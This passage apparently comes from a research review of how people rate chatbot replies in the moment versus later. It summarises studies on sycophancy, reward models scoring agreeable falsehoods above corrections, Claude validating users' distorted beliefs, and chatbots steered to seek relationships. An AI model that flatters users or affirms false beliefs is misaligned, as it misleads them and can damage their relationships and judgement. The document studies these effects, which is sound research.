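The user may also have had no preference until someone asked for one. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, where raters answer without holding any view, from constructed preferences, which raters form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, possibly because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

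Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in this dataset where an annotator's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the figures don't show how common either is among ratings in general. In a second dataset, annotators rated the harmfulness of paired requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time, but this result comes from only three pairs.

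If the caterer constructed her preference when she saw the two drafts, a developer who serves it is serving whatever caught her attention. This weakens the claim that training on her click respects her choice. But she may construct her later rating too, using different cues, such as a bank statement that arrived that morning. A difference between the two ratings would then not show that she had corrected herself. To show that, researchers would need to ask for each judgement more than once and find that both were stable but different.

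Preferences that people form only when asked can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also think annotators have stable preferences in many comparisons where one answer is clearly better. They are more doubtful about value-laden judgements, including those about emotional support and controversial advice, where comfort and frankness are especially likely to conflict.

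### Letting users decide in advance

Developers could ask users what they want before a conversation starts. If the caterer says that she wants the truth even when it hurts, a frank reply gives her what she asked for, and the charge that the developer is imposing its values is much weaker. The reply also can't have influenced her answer, because she hasn't seen it yet.

But an advance wish doesn't settle which of a person's judgements should count. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting people choose between their own conflicting choices, but object that this choice is also made at a distance from the reward, so it can't show that choices made at a distance are the better guide. The wish is also general. Someone who asks a chatbot for honesty about her business plans hasn't said how blunt it should be on the night her father dies.

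A person's advance wishes can also be bad for them. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A developer also needs to know that users really have the wish. Sugden (2016) makes a similar point about policies that nudge people towards healthy lifestyles and are defended as making them better off "as judged by themselves". He distinguishes a widely applicable reading of that phrase, which no longer rules out paternalism, from a more meaningful one that applies to far fewer cases.

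*Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* reports that people's judgements favoured spontaneity about as often, and as strongly, as self-control. Developers therefore can't assume that users who enjoy praise are trying to resist it. In one study, participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying others.

A more cautious approach is to rely on judgements a person holds both before and after the conversation. If the caterer asked for frankness in January and is still glad of it in June, her annoyance on the day carries less weight. This test would also stop the assistant from soothing Alice, because the original Alice would have objected. But it gives no guidance when the two judgements conflict, which is when a developer most needs it. A stricter version, requiring approval from every person the user might become, can rule out every answer to their question.

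Developers can also let users choose a style, such as "frank" or "supportive", while they are calm. Suppose the caterer has three plans to show the chatbot and must choose one style for all of them. Even while she waits for its verdict on the first, with β at 0.5, she values praise throughout at 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 10 and frankness throughout at 4 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 11, so she chooses frankness without needing to be calm. She would most like praise today and frankness from tomorrow, which she values at 12. If she can change the setting mid-conversation, she can choose praise today and make the same exception tomorrow.

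Such a setting also depends on users knowing that they need it. A naive user expects to welcome frankness next time, much as the naive smoker in Laibson (2018) expects to quit next week despite years of failing, so she sees no reason to lock the setting. And a user who chooses the frank style isn't necessarily present-biased. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that people make commitments for other reasons, including the effect on their own beliefs and feelings. A user may choose frankness because she likes to think of herself as someone who can take criticism.

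Other users will calmly choose the supportive style in advance, knowing what it leaves out, and their on-the-spot ratings will also favour comfort. A developer who overrides these users can justify it only by claiming that they will regret their choice later, which they may never do.

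## What people reward on the spot: flattery, reassurance and speed

The four views disagree about how strongly people favour a pleasing reply just after reading it. Researchers have looked for this preference in how people respond to agreement, to reassurance and firm instructions, and to quick replies. The evidence is good for agreement and weaker for reassurance. The largest study of speed found that voters disfavoured answers that appeared instantly. Few researchers followed anyone after a session ended, so most of this work shows what people like but not what harm it does them.

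### Flattery

Anthropic researchers made an early attempt to measure what raters reward, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from those features:

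$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters care about that feature when the others are the same. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in data it was not fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

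No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped, and these raters liked several other things about as much as agreement.

The researchers then tested whether reward models favor agreement over truth. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user, with two true answers, one that only corrected her and one that also explained why she was wrong. The sycophantic answer had an advantage, because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the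 time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the sycophantic answers weren't flattering them. When they chose a falsehood, they probably believed it because they lacked the information to reject it.

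People may react differently when the flattery is about them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal quarrels in which the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

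The earlier version describes two of the experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator. They then saw an AI reply that either backed the narrator or sided with the Reddit users, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds talking to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to endorse them less often.

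The table shows how far the sycophantic group's average differed from the other group's, on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Repair included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

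The second column is more relevant to chatbot users because those participants had a stake in a quarrel of their own. Participants who only imagined the quarrel were closer to annotators judging replies to a stranger. Among those with a real quarrel, the effect on willingness to repair it was just over a third as large, but the preference for sycophantic replies shrank much less.

An advantage of 0.46 points is modest. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.66, which implies that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. If so, a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the other chatbot about 59% of the time, excluding ties. Agreeable replies won about the same share of untied comparisons in two of the public preference datasets.

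There are at least two explanations for the higher ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed, an immediate pleasure that present bias would magnify. But the chatbot also changed what people believed about the quarrel. Someone who now believes she was in the right will think well of a reply that told her so, and may still do so in a month if the belief lasts. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

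They also measured the later harm only indirectly. Just after reading the replies, participants reported how willing they were to apologise, but nobody checked whether they apologised or how the relationship fared. In the live conversations, participants brought conflicts that no outside group had voted on, so some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. And since each experiment compared two kinds of reply, the less sycophantic AI may have caused part of the gap by making people more conciliatory than they would have been on their own.

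An exploratory analysis offers some support for that last possibility. The sycophantic AI was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Users therefore gave lower ratings to the replies that told them more about the other side of the quarrel, which is information that people asking for advice often lack.

The AI's tone seems to matter less than whether it takes the user's side. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the effect was no weaker when the AI wrote in a neutral, machine-like tone, or when the researchers told participants that the reply came from an AI. Making a chatbot sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem if it still took the user's side just as readily.

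The winner may also depend on which question a developer asks. A user might like a validating chatbot more than a challenging one, but say she learned more from the challenging one. Asking her which chatbot taught her more would then produce a different winner, without a month's delay. But people can be wrong about how much they have learned.

### Reassurance and being told what to do

Besides agreement, some users want a chatbot to confirm a suspicion, decide who is to blame or write the message they should send. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in real conversations with Claude. They used AI classifiers so that nobody had to read users' private messages without permission.

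They defined three risks. A conversation could distort a user's beliefs, for example if the model agrees that her colleagues are conspiring against her. It could replace her moral judgement, for example if the model calls her partner "toxic" and tells her to leave. Or it could take over her actions, for example if the model scripts a romantic exchange that she copies word for word. The classifier rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

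Severe risks were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe risk were less common. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Most often, users brought a false belief to the conversation, Claude validated it, and they built on the validation. Claude seldom invented the belief itself. Users who wanted Claude to make a decision asked things like "what should I do" and replied "perfect" to the script it wrote.

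Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three risks, risky conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample as a whole.

They then picked out conversations with signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average when users had adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or taken on a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to the conversation to say that "it wasn't me" or that they regretted it instantly.

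The low approval after harmful actions is weak evidence that people approve less once they live with the consequences. The classifier relied partly on expressions of regret to identify those actions, so low approval in that group was close to guaranteed. Users who followed the advice and were happy with the result would not have been in it. The ratings also came from different people in different conversations, rather than from the same people before and after they acted.

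The finding about beliefs is more informative because it does not depend on regret. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these users did not know their view of reality had been distorted. If so, the high ratings reflect missing information rather than present bias, and the same users might well approve again later.

The approval figures have other limits. Users chose whether to rate, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up after 60 exchanges may have had little to do with the reply the classifier flagged. Most importantly, users had no alternative replies to compare with the ones they got. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband and gets a firm yes may press thumbs-up, but she might have done the same for a reply that helped her work out what she wanted.

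People in distress may also be more likely to thank a chatbot, whatever it writes. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it does not arise only because conversations about relationships get better ratings than those about software. But users with the same kind of problem can still differ in how grateful they are. When the researchers had a reward model choose among replies to the same prompt, it did not strongly favor the riskier ones.

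They also allow that people may simply have a robust desire to defer. Many people would rather have someone else word a difficult letter, just as they would rather have an accountant do their taxes, and they still prefer that afterwards. A thumbs-up from such a person looks the same as one from a user who will wish by evening that she had written the letter herself.

### Fast replies

Waiting for an answer is immediately unpleasant, so a present-biased rater might mark slow answers down. The designers of compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, expected faster answers to seem "more fluent or reliable". *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tests this using a fault in the site's software.

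Many visitors to compar:IA ask the same questions, so in March 2026 the site began storing models' answers to save money. When a question came up again, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared on the screen as the model wrote it, or replayed a stored answer from the same model. The developers added pauses so that replays would also appear gradually, but a fault made the pauses too short. A typical replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a typical new answer.

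Voters did not reward the speed. In 474 votes where a replay faced a new answer and the voter picked a winner, the replay won 22% of the time. Comparing answers to the same prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate that being replayed lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). They also found 265 stored texts that had received such votes both when they unfolded on the screen and when they appeared all at once. These texts won 57% of their votes when they unfolded and 29% when they appeared all at once.

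Voters could attach reasons to their votes. When the same text appeared at once, they were less likely to call it complete and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect. The reasons people give for a rating therefore do not always reflect what caused it.

One possible cause is the "labor illusion", an earlier finding that people value a service more when they can see the work being done. Another is that text is easier to follow when it appears gradually. The votes are not enough to tell which is right. Part of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer still being written, but replays also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers were replays.

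This is a source of error in the labels. A reward model receives only the text, so when an answer loses a vote because of how it appeared, the loss is recorded as evidence against its wording. If the display varies at random, this mostly adds noise. If one model's answers always appear less appealingly, the reward model may learn to score that model's style lower. The effect may be smaller for personal questions, since the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for replay, and many prompts were as simple as asking for the capital of France.

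To study how waiting affects votes, Chen and colleagues used days when a model's provider was busy, which slowed its answers regardless of the question. Across 324,029 conversations, they detected no effect of slower answers on votes. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

Slower answers did make visitors less likely to ask a follow-up question. Doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of one by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were typically about one to two minutes. The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts.

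Impatience therefore appeared in what people did next, not in how they voted. This is partly because a vote compares two answers and cannot record a delay that slows both. A developer who trained on votes would have little reason to make a model faster, but one who trained on conversation length might. Neither measure shows whether the model served the user well, since a user may, for example, stop asking questions because she has what she needs.

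In a laboratory experiment, people even judged answers slightly less favorably when the wait was short. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 American adults use GPT-4o for three tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a distracted coworker. Each participant waited about 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply, and the rest followed at a fixed pace.

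Participants rated the two-second replies at 5.76 for thoughtfulness on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after twenty. They also rated the two-second replies less useful than the nine-second ones (6.19 compared with 6.44). The differences were small, and Tan and colleagues found no significant effect of the wait on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The researchers analysed ratings, workload and how participants used the chatbot, but not the quality of the work participants handed in, so the experiment doesn't show whether the quicker replies served anyone worse.

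A small study of health coaching suggests the opposite. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, collected 280 ratings from seven students. Replies that took less than 10 seconds averaged 4.25 stars out of 5, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. But the study did not randomize the waits. Replies for which the coach used a tool, such as a web search, averaged 4.02 stars, compared with 4.38 for the rest, and only 3.58 when the tool failed. Since using a tool takes time, the students may have disliked the content of the slow replies rather than the wait. Even if the wait itself lowered ratings, response time accounts for only about 3% of the variation in them (correlation −0.18).

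People do not seem to reward brevity either. In one of Chen and colleagues' analyses of compar:IA votes, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often. In the health-coaching study, replies rated four or five stars averaged 2,123 characters, while those rated one or two averaged 1,275. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that raters favour whatever takes the least time to read. They don't prove that raters like length for its own sake, because longer answers may contain more of what people need.

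### Ready answers

A slow, long reply can still save the user work. A student who waits a minute for a full solution to her homework avoids an evening of effort, and people feel effort immediately. Cheung and colleagues found that present bias is stronger for effort than for money, which suggests that an answer that saves work should tempt people more than one that arrives quickly. The Claude users who asked for complete scripts may have been giving in to that temptation, although some may just not have known what to say.

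Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured how ready answers can harm later performance in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with only their books and notes, some also had a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT, which would give them the answer if they asked, and some had a version that used built-in guidance from teachers and gave hints instead. All of them then took an exam without AI.

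Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who had only books and notes, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice than the books-and-notes group and about the same in the exam. This is much firmer evidence of later harm than a stated intention to apologise, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and tested what the students could do afterwards.

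However, the study does not show that students would reward the chatbot that harmed their learning. Each student used only one version, and the main results are test scores, not ratings of the chatbots. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so a thumbs-up from them would have been stronger evidence of missing information than of present bias.

The practice scores also suggest that what helps immediately need not do harm later. Students did better in practice with the chatbot that gave hints than with the one that gave answers. A developer who judged the two versions only by practice scores would have chosen the hint version, which did not harm students' exam results.

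## Whether people judge the same response differently later

Present bias predicts that a user who chooses praise in the moment would have asked for frankness a week earlier. The most direct test is to ask the same people to judge the same responses at different times, but very few researchers have done this. Most of the longer studies collected ratings of new conversations, which show how a user's opinion of a chatbot changes but not whether she still agrees with her earlier ratings.

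### How often people change their minds anyway

People change some of their ratings when asked again, even when nothing has happened in between. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how many. Its participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on personal memories and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

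| First judgement | Chose the same reply again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 58.6% figure is based on only 29 slight preferences, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers used only the strong preferences when they tested their reward model.

If a rater has a real favourite in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time, her two answers will match 68% of the time, because she will pick the favourite twice in 64% of cases and miss it twice in 4%. The overall figure is therefore about what we would expect from people whose opinions never changed but who chose wrongly one time in five.

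Random changes in people's answers can look like regret. If praise and frankness are equally popular, and a developer asks 100 users who chose praise to choose again, about 32 will choose frankness through noise alone. Users who first chose frankness will switch to praise at the same rate. A study that follows up only the people who chose praise will therefore find a lot of apparent regret. A real shift would show up as a difference between the numbers switching in each direction. Of the 24 answers that changed in the three-day test, at least 18 would have had to change in the same direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't report the direction of the changes, and neither kind of reply in the test was written to flatter.

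Part of this instability comes from the act of scoring rather than from unsettled preferences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a test in which annotators scored how similar two responses were, then scored the same pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point on a five-point scale. A third of the scores changed even though the similarity of two texts has little to do with what anyone wants from a chatbot.

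### Ratings two days later

Gebreegziabher and colleagues came closer to the comparison needed to test the theory. Their browser extension, BITE, detected when a user was asking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine practical topics, such as travel or homework, and invited them to rate the conversation on five-point scales. If the user later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed them the original exchange and asked them to rate it again. The email was only a sign that the user might have acted on the advice.

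Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

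The results in every row moved against the chatbot, but only the change in trust was statistically significant at the conventional threshold. If there were no real effects, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time.

The p-values look surprisingly large given the counts. Twenty-nine clarity ratings fell and none rose, which would be overwhelming evidence if each came from a different person. The test gives a p-value of .068 for four observations that all fall, so the researchers probably compared averages for each participant. That would be the right choice, since one disillusioned user can supply many falling ratings, but it would also mean that the result depends on only a few people. Ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale also have more room to fall than to rise, so noise could account for some of the decline.

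Even if the decline is real, it doesn't look like present bias. Present bias doesn't change what a person believes, so it wouldn't make someone think an answer was accurate on Monday and inaccurate on Wednesday. New information can change that judgment. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe (not one of the rated conversations) and needed YouTube to make sense of it.

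In interviews, participants mostly attributed changes like these to trying the advice, checking it elsewhere or being reminded of the context. One wrote that he could judge an answer's accuracy better "with more time to sit with it", but he had also consulted several research papers in between, and he raised his ratings. The fall in ratings in the shopping experiment described earlier fits the same explanation, since customers learned within minutes whether they had bought the right product.

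However, BITE was poorly suited to detecting present bias. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, and relationship advice was rare. Participants did not choose between a pleasant reply and a useful one, or say beforehand what kind of reply they wanted. The study is evidence that people revise ratings when they learn more, but it does not show whether they would also revise them without new information.

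The second rating may also be biased. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias may explain some revisions, and that people who know researchers are watching may become more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her. If repeated surveys make people warier of flattery, their later ratings are partly a result of the surveys themselves.

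### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

People who use a flattering chatbot for weeks have time to tire of it or to notice that its advice turned out badly. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults, one of which lasted three weeks.

All the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to agree with users and support their views. They passed each of the neutral chatbot's replies through a second step that removed any validation, because GPT-4o tends to be sycophantic by default. The study therefore compared affirmation with no affirmation, whereas earlier experiments had often compared it with disagreement.

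The first two studies measured what kinds of support people want and what kinds they get. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value four kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations.

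| Kind of support | Valued more from people than from AI | Sycophantic chatbot rated above neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Neither figure for informational support differs reliably from zero, so the sycophantic chatbot was not reliably better at advice. It did best at the kinds of support that people said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

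In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in and then discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by that person (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough (0.26).

In the three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations on topics the researchers had built around actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so bad validation could do some harm.

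The sycophantic chatbot's appeal lasted. Across the twelve sessions, people who used it felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who used either of the other chatbots. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, faster than in the neutral group, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Mood after the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. People with the sycophantic chatbot also became almost as willing to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale.

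However, participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions slightly lower than the neutral group did (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, not as a main outcome. They found no sign that people spent less time with others, felt more understood by them, or became more open to being wrong.

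Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot made human company seem worse by comparison. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and in a statistical model the gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers didn't randomise the gap itself, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction. They also tested another explanation, that sycophantic chatbots turn users against the people they are in conflict with. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This fits the suspicion that in the *Science* experiments on quarrels, the less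 agreeable chatbot caused part of the difference by making people more conciliatory.

Users in the trial who got flattery kept liking it, with no sign of the regret that critics of on-the-spot ratings expect from present bias. But participants rated each of their twelve conversations only right after it ended, so we don't know, for example, what they thought in week three of the advice they got in week one.

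Asking the participants might not have revealed the harm anyway. A woman who enjoys her friends' company a fifth of a point less than she would have if she had used the neutral chatbot cannot tell, because she has no experience of the alternative. Only the comparison between groups shows the loss. Even a rating collected a month later may miss some of the harm a reply does, because it records only the user's opinion of the reply.

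In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots for three turns each, unlabeled and in random order, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. They tended to say it had understood them best, and they were more likely than people who chose the challenging chatbot to say their choice was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

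The two studies don't establish that people's preferences reversed, because they used different people and different questions. The results look like the reversal that present bias predicts, since people said they cared less about being understood by an AI in the first study and chose an AI for understanding them in the second. But the first study covered whether support matters more from a person or a machine, not which style of chatbot people would want next week. The 54.6% might have chosen the same one in advance.

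A five-day trial at Google DeepMind also suggests that people's opinions of a chatbot don't necessarily worsen with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice every day from a chatbot that either had information about them or didn't. How competent, useful and close they found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, and they found it more competent as the sessions went on. Here too, participants rated a new conversation in each session.

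### Wanting that outlasts liking

In a larger experiment, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots did fade. These chatbots behave as if they want a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have emotions and experiences of their own, and showing an interest in the user's life. The two trials included 3,534 British adults in all.

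The researchers adjusted the chatbots by changing the numbers inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one detached, to train a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, that is added to the model's own numbers at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes detached ones more likely. Multiplying it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five chatbots on a graded scale. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but a user can get a chatbot to abandon its instructions much more easily. The vector also affected how much the model agreed with users. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the multiplier went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly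 wider range than the trials used.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of the five chatbots for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The other 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

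The researchers borrowed the distinction between wanting and liking from the study of addiction, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They measured liking after every conversation, with sliders from "boring" to "engaging" and from "dislike" to "like". They measured wanting once a week, by asking how strongly people agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. All the scales ran from 0 to 100.

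In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the detached ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because users found the relationship-seeking chatbots a little less engaging over time and the detached ones more so. But people came to want the chatbots more. Their sadness at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. These chatbots also left people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, their users showed no measurable gain in emotional or social health over users of the detached ones.

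At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time and earned no extra pay. 44% accepted. Their odds of accepting were about twice those of people who had only one session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. But users of the relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of the detached ones, so this test doesn't clearly support the difference in reported sadness.

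Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They found that 23.0% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. But 41% of people came to like their chatbot less and 68% came to want it more, so 28% would show both changes by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The randomised comparison is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a detached one, and about one more for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

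The researchers conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Their data support this. The same chatbots were ahead at the start and at the end, but a developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated their lead almost threefold.

Present bias also isn't needed to explain why enjoyment faded, since novelty wears off even for someone without present bias (β = 1). Each rating again described a conversation that had just finished, so nobody reversed an earlier judgment. The growing wanting is harder to explain with the economic model. Someone who misses a chatbot more as she enjoys it less isn't overweighting the pleasure of the moment, because that pleasure is shrinking. If anything, her case weakens the assumption that wanting a reply shows how much she will like it.

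It isn't clear why flattery kept its appeal over twelve sessions while relationship-seeking lost much of its appeal over twenty. The two trials used different models and topics and took place in different countries. Perhaps jokes and professed feelings become repetitive, whereas agreement is about something new each time.

In the main trial, relationship-seeking made no overall difference to how helpful participants found the chatbot (0.2 points), and this hardly changed over the month. Participants could apparently tell on the first day that a more charming chatbot was no more useful. A developer worried about charm influencing ratings might therefore do better to ask about helpfulness than to wait four weeks before collecting ratings.

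### Asking about the long run

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked 161 people who give advice for a living, such as teachers, counsellors and personnel staff, to rank replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. The four replies to each post were the top-rated Reddit comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The experts first ranked the replies from best to worst overall. They then imagined the person following each piece of advice consistently for several months, and ranked the replies again by long-run benefit.

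The chatbots' lead over the Reddit comments was wider on the second question, which asked about long-run benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well overall, and GPT-4o did slightly better on long-run benefit, but the difference was not significant. A second study with 49 experts compared replies that a language model had edited. Edited Reddit comments came first overall, but edited GPT-4o replies came first on long-run benefit.

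Present bias can't explain why the order changed, because no time passed between the two rankings and the experts had nothing to gain or lose from a stranger's self-discipline. They may have been answering a narrower question the second time. They may also have reconsidered the responses, since they always gave the overall ranking first. Developers could misinterpret any difference between early and late ratings, because a follow-up survey usually asks something slightly different from the original thumbs-up.

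Thinking about the future didn't clearly turn the experts against pleasing replies either. They had rated GPT-4o's replies as slightly more aimed at pleasing the user than GPT-5's, yet GPT-4o was the model that gained when they were asked about the long run. Kumar and colleagues measured perceived quality and didn't follow the people who had asked for help, so we don't know whether the experts were right about the benefits.

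### The state a rater is in

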